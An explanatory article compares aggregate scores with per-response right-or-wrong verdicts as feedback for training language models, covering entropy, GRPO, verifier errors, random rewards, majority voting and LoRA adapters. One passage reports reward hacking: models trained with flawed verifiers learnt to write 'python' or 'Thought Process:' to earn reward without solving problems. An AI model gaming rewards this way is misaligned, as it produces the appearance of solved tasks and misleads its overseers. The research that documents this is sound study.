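# Aggregate scores and right-or-wrong verdicts on single responses as feedback for training language models

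## What an aggregate score says and what a verdict on each response says

Developers test a language model by giving it questions and checking its answers. They can record the results as an aggregate score, which is one number for a whole set of answers, usually the share that were right. They can also record a verdict on each answer, which labels it right or wrong. A developer or an automatic procedure can use either kind of result as feedback to decide how to improve the model. Neither includes an explanation of what went wrong, but verdicts give much more information about which answers to encourage.

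A language model takes in a piece of text, the prompt, and produces a response, which here means its complete output, including any reasoning it writes before its final answer. The response depends on the model's parameters, the many adjustable numbers inside it, and usually also on chance, so the same prompt can lead to different responses. Training changes the model's behavior by changing its parameters. Feedback can also be used to choose between finished models without changing their parameters, as when a company keeps the version with the best score out of eight. Feedback that is good enough for choosing a model may be poor for training one.

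Verdicts come from a verifier, which can be a program, an answer key, a person or another model. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for mathematics and programming, in which the model writes out its full reasoning and a rule-based program assigns a 1 or a 0 according to the final answer. *SUPERNOVA* (2026) describes one such program, which extracts the final answer, strips away formatting and phrases such as "The answer is:", converts the rest to lower case and compares it with a reference answer. Equal numbers match even if their notation differs, and so do "(A)" and "A".

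Fixed rules do not suit every question. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) lists some alternatives, including model-based verifiers, rewards that use probabilities, and majority voting, which uses the most common answer among the model's own responses in place of a reference answer. *Search, Verify and Feedback* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) contrasts programs, which give consistent and interpretable results but lack flexibility, with model-based verifiers, which adapt to more kinds of task but work probabilistically. Two programs can also disagree about the same response. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) checks arithmetic answers with a lenient program and a strict one. The lenient program looks for a number in several places, ending with the last number in the response. The strict program accepts only a number on its own line in the requested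 format, so it rejects a correct number in the wrong place that the lenient program accepts.

Write r₁, r₂, …, r_N for the verdicts on N responses, each of them 1 or 0. The aggregate score is their average:

S = (1/N)(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N)

Anyone who has the verdicts can compute the score. Recovering the verdicts from the score is possible only when S = 1, which means every response was right, or S = 0, which means every response was wrong.

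If a model answers ten questions and gets seven right, there are 10!/(7! × 3!) = 120 possible sets of seven correct answers. A score of 0.7 fits all of them, whereas the ten verdicts show which one occurred. A developer who wants to work on the three failures can't identify them from that score alone, though a series of scores on deliberately varied sets of answers can narrow them down. The score can also hide changes over time. If the model scores 0.7 again after more training, it may have got the same seven questions right, or it may have learnt to answer all three that it used to miss and lost three others.

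### Counting the difference in bits

In information theory, the unit for this difference is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Identifying one of 120 equally likely patterns takes log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits, or about seven such questions.

An answer that one could nearly have predicted contains less than a bit. Entropy is the average information in an outcome before anyone sees it, and for a verdict on a response that has probability p of being right it is

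H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A right-or-wrong verdict carries the most information, 1 bit, when the model's chance of success p is ½, and none when the model always succeeds or always fails. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates that in a group of eight responses to the same prompt, each verdict carries 1.00 bit when four are right, about 0.81 when two are right, and about 0.54 when one is right.

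The entropies of independent outcomes add up, so N independent verdicts carry N × H(p) bits. For 100 responses that each have an even chance of being right, that makes 100 bits. The score for the same 100 responses can take only 101 values, which already limits it to log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits, and since values near 0.5 are far more likely than values near 0 or 1, its entropy is lower still. The Book of Statistical Proofs' *Shannon entropy* derives the exact figure: the entropy of the number right is N × H(p) minus the expected value of log₂ of the number of patterns that fit it. For large N a simpler expression comes very close, one that *Entropy power inequality for a family of discrete random variables* (2010) takes from earlier work by Knessl:

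½ log₂(2πeNp(1 − p))

With N = 100 and p = ½, this gives about 4.4 bits, less than a twentieth of the information in the verdicts. The gap widens with more responses. At 10,000 responses, the verdicts carry 10,000 bits and the score about 7.7. The error of the approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/N, by the bounds in *Sharp Bounds on the Entropy of the Poisson Law and Related Quantities* (2010), and is negligible here.

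The information in the seven-out-of-ten example splits in the same way. If each response had an even chance of being right, the ten verdicts carry 10 bits in total. Learning that seven were right gives about 3.1 bits, and learning which seven gives the other 6.9. *A Practical & Unified Notation for Information-Theoretic Quantities in ML* (2021) gives the general form of this split. Once the number of successes is known, every arrangement of them is equally likely, so the remaining uncertainty is the logarithm of the number of arrangements.

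If all the responses have the same unknown chance of being right, the score contains everything the verdicts reveal about that chance, which makes it what statisticians call a sufficient statistic. A developer who wants to know only how often the model succeeds therefore doesn't need the individual verdicts. The 95.6 bits lost in the example of 100 responses record which responses succeeded, and a training method may need that information. For instance, the RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that policy gradient methods make a response more likely if its number is positive and less likely if it is negative, so they need a number for each response. In practice, questions also differ in difficulty, and the verdicts then show which kinds of question the model fails, information that the score doesn't preserve.

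The number of bits in feedback limits how much it can convey but does not measure how useful it is. Policy gradient training works, even though Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* puts its yield at about one bit per attempt, far less than ordinary training on text. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) examines how the method can work with so little information.

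### What a verdict leaves out

A verdict of "wrong" gives little information about a response, as a problem from the training data of Zhu and colleagues shows. The problem asks for the surface area of a 3 × 3 × 3 metre cube after someone drills a 1 × 1 metre tunnel through the centre of each pair of opposite faces. The outside of the cube keeps 48 square metres. Three tunnels with four walls each would add 36 if they did not meet, but they cross in the middle of the cube, which removes 12 square metres of wall. The correct total is 48 + 24 = 72. Of eight responses, two ended in 72 and six in 84 because they ignored the crossing.

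Each of the six gets a 0. That score does not identify the correct answer, 72, the line where the reasoning failed after a correct calculation of the outer surface, or the cause of the error, which was the crossing of the tunnels. A verdict of "wrong" reveals the right answer only when a question has two possible answers. With four options it rules out one, and on an open question like this it rules out one number among indefinitely many. A verdict of "right" can also hide faulty reasoning, because a verifier that checks only the final answer gives a 1 to a correct number however the model reached it.

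A verdict also doesn't show how close a response came to being correct. When Zhu and colleagues had the model continue from the opening of a successful response, three of the eight new attempts ended in 78. Those attempts accounted for the tunnels crossing but subtracted 6 square metres instead of 12. They were closer to being correct than the attempts that ended in 84, but both groups received a 0.

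A strict right-or-wrong reward can stop a weak model from learning. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) trained a small model to sort words into categories, once with a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, and once with a graded reward computed from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The average graded reward rose from about 0.1 to between 0.35 and 0.5. The average strict reward stayed close to zero for 100,000 attempts, because exact matches were too rare for the model to learn from. These results show that only the graded reward gave the model a usable signal, but they don't show how much better the model became with it, because the two averages are on different scales.

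A graded reward of this kind applies to one response, as a verdict does, and authors do not agree on names for the two. "Response-level reward" can cover both. "Outcome reward" often means a 1 or a 0 for the final answer, but not always. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "outcome-level" with "step-level" supervision, a distinction about what the feedback applies to, whether or not it is binary. In *RLAnything* (2026), the outcome reward for a task on a computer is the result of an evaluation script run on the whole task, while for programming it is the share of tests that the model's code passes. A program that passes seven tests out of ten thus receives 0.7, which looks like an aggregate score but belongs to a single response. "Pass rate" is also ambiguous, since it means the share of tests passed by one program in *RLAnything* and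 the share of successful responses to one prompt in the work of Zhu and colleagues.

### What an aggregate score is good for

Many decisions concern a model as a whole. A company deciding whether to release a model, or which of two models to release, needs to know how well each performs in general, and a list of 10,000 verdicts doesn't show that until someone adds them up. Aggregate scores also let researchers compare training methods and track a model's progress.

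Zhu and colleagues use aggregate scores to compare their training method with a standard one, both at a single step and over the whole course of training. The scores come from SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair faults in real software. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the new method was faster but no better in the end. After 290 training steps the model scored 0.422 under the new method and 0.368 under the standard one, but the standard method reached 0.426 by step 410. Comparing only the scores at step 290 would wrongly suggest a clear gain in final quality. A smaller model, with 14 billion parameters, reached a higher peak under the new method, 0.295 against 0.274.

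Chance affects a score more when the test is short. Zhu and colleagues average eight runs for each score they report, and they give the standard deviation between runs of the same model. It was between 0.005 and 0.013 on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, and between 0.035 and 0.056 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 questions. A gap of five points (0.05) between two single runs on AIME could easily be luck.

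An aggregate score measures how a model performs now, which can be a poor guide to how it will perform after more training. Mao and colleagues took versions of OLMo, an openly published language model, from two stages of its training. Both scored 3.5% on arithmetic problems. They then trained both in the same way with rewards for correct answers, and in the best runs one reached 8.5% and the other 55%.

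Mao and colleagues also prove that choosing one of N finished candidates conveys at most log₂ N bits of information, or three bits for eight training runs. The limit covers only the choice, and publishing all eight scores conveys more. It also doesn't restrict how useful the choice can be, since one bit is enough to pick a perfect model over a poor one if the perfect model is already among the candidates.

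### From one number to a full demonstration

Aggregate scores and verdicts belong to a longer range of feedback types. Guan and colleagues sort what verifiers produce into binary labels, numerical scores, rankings and text, in rising order of information. Tayal and colleagues describe a similar range for training on written criticism, which they call a compression spectrum. Some methods keep the whole criticism in the training data. Others use it only to filter responses, or reduce it to a number for each step, and the most compressed methods reduce a judgement to a single number. The coarsest unit that Guan and colleagues consider is one whole response, so an aggregate score extends their order downwards. A full demonstration, in which the learner sees a correct response written out, extends it upwards. For the cube problem the range looks like this:

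| Feedback | What it contains | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate score | 0.25 for the eight responses | Which two were right |
| Verdict on each response | A 0 for a response that ends in 84 | The answer, the error and how near it was |
| Graded score on each response | A higher number for 78 than for 84 | The answer and the error |
| Written criticism | A note that the tunnels cross in the central cube | Often the corrected working |
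| Full demonstration | A worked solution that ends in 72 | Where the model's own attempt went wrong |

The order is only rough. A ranking of two responses carries at most one bit, and a finely graded score can carry more, although Guan and colleagues place rankings higher. A demonstration is long but includes no comment on the model's own mistake.

A worked solution can carry far more information than a right-or-wrong verdict because it is longer. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much information a model gets from each token of training text (a token is a word or part of a word). The estimate is at most 16 bits early in training, and at most about 3 once the model has learnt to predict most of the text. Even at 3 bits per token, a solution of 1,000 tokens provides about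 3,000 bits, while a verdict provides at most one. However, a good part of those 3,000 bits concerns the solution's wording rather than the mathematics.

Richer feedback also costs more and introduces its own errors. Tayal and colleagues note that having people mark each step of a response is expensive, and that models trained on written criticism may learn to follow it even when it is wrong. Demonstrations need an author who can solve the problem. A program that judges responses to the cube problem needs only the answer, 72, and can check as many responses as the model can write.

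## Reinforcement learning from right-or-wrong verdicts

The simplest way to train a model on verdicts is to have it imitate its own right responses. A developer samples several responses to each question, discards the wrong ones, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the right ones more probable. The adjusted model then writes new responses, and the cycle repeats. In the cube problem, the developer trains the model on the two responses that end in 72 and discards the six that end in 84.

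Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, can use all eight responses because it can make a response less probable as well as more probable. The usual method for mathematics and programming is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of policy gradient.

### From verdicts to a policy gradient

The "policy" is the model's way of choosing responses. Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes response y to a given prompt, and r(y) the verdict on that response. The model's chance of answering correctly is the total probability of its right responses:

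J = Σ π(y) r(y)

where the sum runs over all possible responses. The gradient of J, written ∇J, is the direction of change in the parameters that raises J fastest. Only π depends on the parameters, so ∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y).

This sum has far too many terms to compute. The identity ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y) turns it into an expected value, E, over the responses that the model itself writes:

∇J = E[r(y) g(y)], where g(y) = ∇log π(y)

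Here g(y) is the change in the parameters that makes response y more probable, and a computer can calculate it for any response the model has written. N sampled responses therefore give an estimate of ∇J:

(1/N)(r₁g₁ + r₂g₂ + … + r_N g_N)

When verdicts are 1 or 0, a step along this estimate is the same as one step of imitating the right responses. The verifier supplies only the numbers r, so any kind of verifier works.

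A small change to the formula brings in the wrong responses. Probabilities always add up to 1, so the model can't make all its responses more probable at once, and the expected value of g(y) is zero. Subtracting a fixed reference level b from every verdict therefore leaves the expected update as it was:

∇J = E[(r(y) − b) g(y)]

The difference r(y) − b between a response's reward and the reference level b is the response's advantage. If b is 0.25, a right response has an advantage of 0.75 and a wrong one has −0.25, so training pushes the model away from wrong responses. A well-chosen b also makes the estimate less noisy.

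### How GRPO compares each verdict with its group

GRPO, which came out of the DeepSeekMath project in 2024, takes the reference level from the model's other attempts at the same prompt. The model writes a group of G responses, and each response gets the advantage

A = (r − group average) / (group standard deviation)

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) set out this formula and the rest of the method in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. For the cube problem, with two right responses out of eight, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. A right response gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and a wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Before rounding, the two positive advantages and six negative ones sum to zero.

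The same verdict counts for more when it is rare:

| Right responses out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

GRPO thus uses both kinds of feedback. The group average is an aggregate score for one prompt and shows how hard the prompt currently is for the model. Each verdict then shows whether a response did better or worse than the average. GRPO strongly reinforces a success on a hard prompt and strongly discourages a failure on an easy one. Some variants drop the division by the standard deviation, including Dr. GRPO, which Gupta and Joshi (2026) mention in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier errors.

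Every token in a response receives the same advantage. In a response that ends in 84, the correct calculation of the cube's outer surface and the mistake about the tunnels both receive −0.58. Step-level labels, covered in a later section, address this by judging each step separately.

GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of responses, and a rule called clipping limits them. With a typical limit of 20%, a rewarded response stops raising a token's probability once the token is 20% more probable than when the model wrote it. Likewise, a penalised response stops lowering a token's probability once the token is 20% less probable. Clipping affects the results of the experiments with random rewards described below.

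### Groups without signal

If all the verdicts in a group agree, each equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. When each response has probability p of being right, the verdicts in a group of eight all agree with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is less than 1% at p = 0.5. It is about 66% at p = 0.05, almost always because every response is wrong, and at p = 0.95, almost always because every response is right.

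Larger groups are less likely to receive identical verdicts, but they take more compute. At a success rate of 5%, every response is wrong in 44% of groups of 16, but in just under 4% of groups of 64. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, sampled 16 responses to each of 256 mathematics prompts from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen family. In 92 of the 256 groups, all the verdicts were the same, so more than a third of the prompts gave no signal. DAPO, another variant of GRPO that Gupta and Joshi describe, filters out such groups.

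Plain imitation also gets no examples to copy from an all-wrong group, but it still gets eight from an all-right group, even though the model no longer needs them.

### A policy gradient from the average alone

Suppose a developer knows only the average r̄ of the N verdicts in a batch. Every response must then receive the same number. The natural estimate multiplies the average, less a fixed reference level b, by the sum of all the gradients:

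(r̄ − b)(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

This gives the same expected update as the individual verdicts. Multiplied out, the expression contains a term r_j g_i/N for every pair of responses i and j. If i and j are different responses, the verdict r_j is independent of the gradient g_i, and since gradients average to zero, so does the term. The terms with b average to zero for the same reason. In the remaining N terms, the verdict and the gradient belong to the same response. Each of these terms has the expected value ∇J/N, so they add up to ∇J.

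The drawback is that the gradient estimate is noisy. To simplify the calculation, let every response have the same probability p of being right, and set b = p. Let V be the average squared length of a gradient, the same for right and wrong responses. Suppose also that ∇J is small compared with the noise, as it usually is for a single response.

- With individual verdicts, the estimate is an average of N independent terms, each with variance of about p(1 − p)V. Its variance is about p(1 − p)V/N.
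- With the average alone, r̄ − p has variance p(1 − p)/N, and the summed gradients have an average squared length of NV. The variance of their product is about p(1 − p)V.

The second variance is N times the first. It would be larger still without a reference level, because r̄, which multiplies the whole random sum, would stay near p rather than near zero. The variance would then be about N²p times that of an estimate from individual verdicts that also lacks a reference level.

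In the cube problem, the noise comes from giving every response in a batch the same adjustment. If the reference level is 0.20 and the batch scores 0.25, all eight responses get +0.05, including the six wrong ones that end in 84. If the next batch has only one right response, it scores 0.125, and all eight get −0.075, including the right one. Right responses get a higher average adjustment than wrong ones only over many batches, because they appear more often in the batches that score well.

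For a training batch of 1,024 prompts with eight responses each, N is 8,192. Training with only batch averages would take about 8,192 batches, or 67 million responses, to match the precision that individual verdicts give in one batch. This disadvantage applies to policy gradients but not to every use of an average. Evolution strategies, which a later section covers, give each altered copy of a model its own score. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) found them about as accurate as GRPO on four tasks.

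### Training on wrong responses only

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated what a model learns from right responses from what it learns from wrong ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that specialises in mathematics, on the 7,500 training problems of a collection called MATH. In one run, only right responses affected the parameters, each with a reward of +1. In another, only wrong responses did, each with −1. Other runs used GRPO and similar methods on both. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that were right on three tests:

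| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 6.1 | 41.0 |
| Right responses only | 74.1 | 11.6 | 62.6 |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7 | 10.0 | 60.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 10.3 | 61.7 |
| Both, with right responses at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 10.6 | 62.0 |

A model that never received a reward for a right response did almost as well as one trained with GRPO. The differences between the trained models are small, especially for a test as short as AIME.

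The right-only run, a test of imitation, also made the model's responses less varied, so the share of MATH problems that it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 96.9% to 91.2%. After wrong-only training, the share was still 96.9%. The contrast was bigger for a second model, Qwen3-4B, which can reason at length in a "thinking" mode. Zhu, Xia and colleagues trained it with that mode switched off. Wrong-only training raised its MATH score to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% that it reaches with thinking on, whereas right-only training did not improve its score.

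In principle, right-only and wrong-only training have the same aim. The probabilities of all right and all wrong responses add up to 1, so lowering the total for wrong responses raises the total for right ones by the same amount. The results differ because training uses only a few responses to each prompt. Right-only training raises the probability of the correct responses in that small set and lowers the probability of all others, including other correct solutions. It continues to do so after the model has mastered the problem, whereas wrong-only training stops once the model no longer makes mistakes.

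Zhu, Xia and colleagues also worked out where the probability goes when training penalises a wrong choice. In the cube problem, a model might give the final answer 84 a probability of 0.7, the correct answer 72 a probability of 0.2, and 78 a probability of 0.1. A penalty for 84 changes the internal scores behind these probabilities in the proportions −0.21, +0.14 and +0.07. The score for 72 rises twice as much as the score for 78 because 72 was already twice as probable. If 78 had been more probable than 72, the same penalty would have raised the score of 78 more than that of 72. A verdict of "wrong" therefore works well when the model already gives the right answer a relatively high probability. This suits the two models in the experiment, which were both from the Qwen family and had strong mathematical training.

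With wrong-only training, performance declined noticeably over hundreds of updates. Giving right responses a tenth of the usual weight avoided the decline and tied with a method called PPO for the best MATH score in the table.

*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that near-misses give a much stronger learning signal than random wrong answers. It proposes training a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. Ordinary verdicts score both kinds of wrong answer 0, so any difference in learning signal has to come from which responses are used for training.

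### Random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced verdicts with coin tosses to test whether the verdicts cause the model's improvement. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under several rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH collection. The model scored 49.4% before training.

| Reward of 1 for | Gain in percentage points |
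|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer that the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| An answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct verdicts, even though they contain no information about correctness. This can't be explained by most responses being right, because responses that score below the reference level are penalised. If most of the rewarded responses are right, so are most of the penalised ones, and the two effects should cancel.

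Shao and colleagues noticed that the model often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it couldn't run it. Before training, 65% of its responses included code, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, from 36.8% to 15.2%. Random rewards also mostly failed to help models from the Llama and OLMo families.

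Shao and colleagues attribute the push towards code to clipping. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to hit the 20% limit, which is impossible, so the limit never applies to it. A less likely token reaches its limit sooner. The effects of random rewards therefore no longer cancel out, and the model does more of what it already tended to do. When they removed the effect of clipping in three ways, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, although performance in single runs could still rise or fall by chance. The 2026 revision of the paper adds a warning that such gains may not reflect real improvement in ability.

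In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the MATH-500 test during its original training. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test published after Qwen was trained, its figures dropped to 0% and 2%. Part of the apparent gain also came from a poor starting score, since the model before reinforcement learning did better without the standard chat format.

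Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model, random ones gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and inverted ones quickly ruined its performance. The correct reward in this test was a graded score for closeness to the answer, because exact matches were too rare to learn from. The experiment is good evidence against random rewards, but it doesn't show how well right-or-wrong verdicts would have worked.

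Memorisation may not fully explain the gains from random rewards. Chen and colleagues report such gains in Llama and QwQ, and they argue that clipping is too weak to act as a learning signal. They argue that it instead makes the model more confident in its usual responses, which does not by itself guarantee better answers. Mao and colleagues found that the prompt also matters. When they trained OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens, adding an instruction to solve a maths problem sharply changed the result.

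Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute open, since the experiments differ in their prompts, models and clipping. All sides agree that the starting model matters, so a higher test score after training doesn't prove that the verdicts taught the model anything. Comparing the results with those of a run with random rewards, on questions newer than the model, is a much better check.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

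Real verifiers make mistakes but are more accurate than chance. Suppose a verifier accepts a fraction f of wrong responses and rejects a fraction m of right ones, and that these errors are otherwise random. The expected reward is then f for a wrong response and 1 − m for a right one. Once the group average is subtracted, the expected update is proportional to the difference between these rewards, which is 1 − f − m, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier. If f and m are both 0.3, the expected update keeps its direction but is 40% as large as with a perfect verifier. If both are 0.5, the expected update is zero, and if both are higher, it reverses and trains the model towards wrong responses.

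Gupta and Joshi give error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500. A rule-based program rejected 10.4% of right responses and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of right responses and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If the errors were random, about 90% of the signal would remain with the program and about 50% with the language model.

Wilson and colleagues tested what happens when errors in the verdicts are not random. They stored a compressed gradient for each of Qwen3-1.7B-Base's responses to several hundred prompts, so they could change the verdicts and recalculate the update without collecting new responses. They compared the directions of two updates by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite directions. The values below are corrected for the limited number of prompts, and this correction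 can push an estimate slightly above 1.

| Share of verdicts flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped by a rule about length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The rule marked the longest right responses as wrong and the shortest wrong responses as right. The expected update still pointed in the correct direction when about 30% of the verdicts were flipped at random, but it pointed slightly the wrong way when the rule flipped the same share.

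The reason lies in how errors add up over a batch. A hundred errors of equal size in unrelated directions combine to about ten times the size of one, whereas a hundred in the same direction combine to a hundred times. The correct signals share a direction, so in a large batch they outgrow random errors but not shared ones. For a batch in which a share ε of the prompts have wrong labels, Wilson and colleagues show that the sideways error, relative to the correct update, levels off at

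ε (s_e/s_g) √(ρ_e/ρ_g)

Here s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of the error and of the correct gradient for one prompt, and ρ_e and ρ_g measure how much the errors and the correct gradients, respectively, point the same way across prompts. A large enough batch removes the error if ρ_e is zero, but otherwise some error remains at any batch size, and in this sense shared errors do lasting harm. Wilson and colleagues measured this effect on a model with fixed parameters and did not train models on the flipped verdicts.

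Training runs reviewed by Gupta and Joshi show that random errors in the verdicts still hurt training. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% with correct rewards. Prior exposure to that test may have helped Qwen, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. Plesner and colleagues found that flipping just 10% of individual verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Even when updates are right on average, errors can make them smaller and noisier, so the model may improve less before training ends.

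Shared errors become worse when the model can learn to cause them. Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that accepted any response containing the word "python". The model learnt to write the word instead of solving the problem, and its accuracy on arithmetic ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. Obtaining a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure is called reward hacking. Zhao and colleagues used a language model as the verifier, and it tended to accept phrases that sounded like the start of an argument. Eventually 94% of the responses consisted of the words "Thought Process:". A low initial error rate offers little protection, because training makes a successful trick more common. In Egashira and colleagues' tests, however, the model did not adopt a trick that worked only half the time.

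### Majority votes instead of an answer key

A model can also produce its own verdicts by majority voting. A response gets a 1 if it ends in its group's most common answer, even if that answer is wrong. In the cube problem, the six responses that end in 84 would get a 1 and the two correct ones would get a 0.

The verdicts can be much more accurate than the votes. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. This can happen when the wrong answers differ from one another. If all 16 responses are wrong and the most common answer appears twice, those two responses are wrongly rewarded, but the other 14 correctly receive a 0.

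The remaining errors mostly cancel. On five models, Wilson and colleagues found that the expected update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the one from correct verdicts, within the margin of error. Of 76 prompts with a wrong majority vote, the full batch's update still raised the expected share of right responses on 82%, because the other prompts outweighed each prompt's own wrong label. At batch sizes of 64 or more, a prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to that prompt.

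Correct verdicts produced a better model than majority voting, however. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each kind of reward and gave the model 64 attempts at every MATH-500 problem. Before training, its most common answer was right for 74.7% of the problems. Majority-vote training raised this to 77.2%, and correct verdicts raised it to 84.5%. The accuracy of single attempts rose by similar amounts, 23.7 percentage points with majority voting and 26.2 with correct verdicts. Majority voting mainly taught the model to give its most common answer more consistently, while correct verdicts did more to change which answer was most common.

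Longer runs can fail altogether. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of majority-vote rewards that were correct fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. Providing correct labels for some of the problems can prevent such a collapse. In another study in their review, labels for 20% of the problems were enough when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

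## How much a model can learn from one bit per response

A model that learns only from right-or-wrong verdicts receives at most one bit of information per response. A small set of adjustable numbers should therefore be enough to hold everything the model learns from this kind of reinforcement learning, a prediction that Thinking Machines Lab tested in 2025.

### Low-rank adapters and the bit count

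Most of a language model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called weight matrices, and full training adjusts every entry. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each matrix W as it is and adds a correction built from two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only B and A, which together form the adapter. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 1, the smallest setting, B is a single column and A is a single row, so the adapter for that matrix has 8,192 numbers. Higher ranks add columns to B and rows to A, and can express a wider range of changes.

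Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems from MATH and from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. It used a simple policy gradient method that, like GRPO, compares each response with others to the same problem. The researchers tried a range of learning rates, which set the size of each training step, for every adapter size. At the best rate, rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full training, within the noise of the runs. On DeepMath, a bigger and harder collection, Qwen3-8B's learning curves were nearly identical for small adapters, large adapters and full training. In training to imitate written text, by contrast, small adapters fell behind once the dataset held more than they could store.

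The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 responses to each, so its verdicts supplied at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters. Thinking Machines Lab assumed that each parameter can store about 2 bits, so the adapter could hold about 6 million bits, almost 20 times what the verdicts could supply. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) later tested this assumption in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* by training adapters to memorise random text, and measured between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter on a small model. By the same count, a small adapter could also hold the bits from much larger training runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, generated 16 responses to each of 32 questions in each of 10,400 training steps, for a total of 5.3 million responses and at most 5.3 million bits.

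The limit of one bit follows from the form of the policy gradient. The gradient of a response doesn't depend on whether the response was right, so all the information about correctness comes from the advantage, which multiplies that gradient. In a group of eight responses, eight verdicts determine all the advantages, so the group provides at most eight bits. A model could learn more from an attempt through other methods, such as training it to predict what a program will print.

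The count shows that a rank-1 adapter has enough capacity, but not that it can make the right changes. Anyone with the original model, the problems, the random numbers used in sampling and the 320,000 verdicts could rerun full training and get exactly the same model. In that sense, full training also adds no more than 320,000 bits, even though it changes billions of parameters. A rank-1 adapter can make only some of the changes that full training can, and it took the experiment to show that a good one is among them.

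### When success is rare

Verdicts usually carry less than one bit. If a model succeeds once in 100 attempts, a success is a surprise worth log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits, but each of the 99 failures is worth only about 0.0145 bits because it was almost certain. The average is

H(0.01) = 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.08 bits

and it is the same for a model that succeeds 99 times in 100. At that rate the 320,000 verdicts of the MATH run would carry about 26,000 bits. Seeing the correct answer has the opposite pattern. If a question has one right answer, to which the model gives probability p, seeing it conveys −log₂ p bits:

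| Success rate | Average bits from a verdict | Bits from seeing the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 |

Verdicts are therefore least informative when the model has the most to learn. If each tenfold rise in the success rate takes about the same amount of training, a model that starts at one success in 100,000 spends most of its training at success rates so low that verdicts provide almost no information. Developers avoid this by first training the model on text until it succeeds fairly often, and by choosing questions of moderate difficulty.

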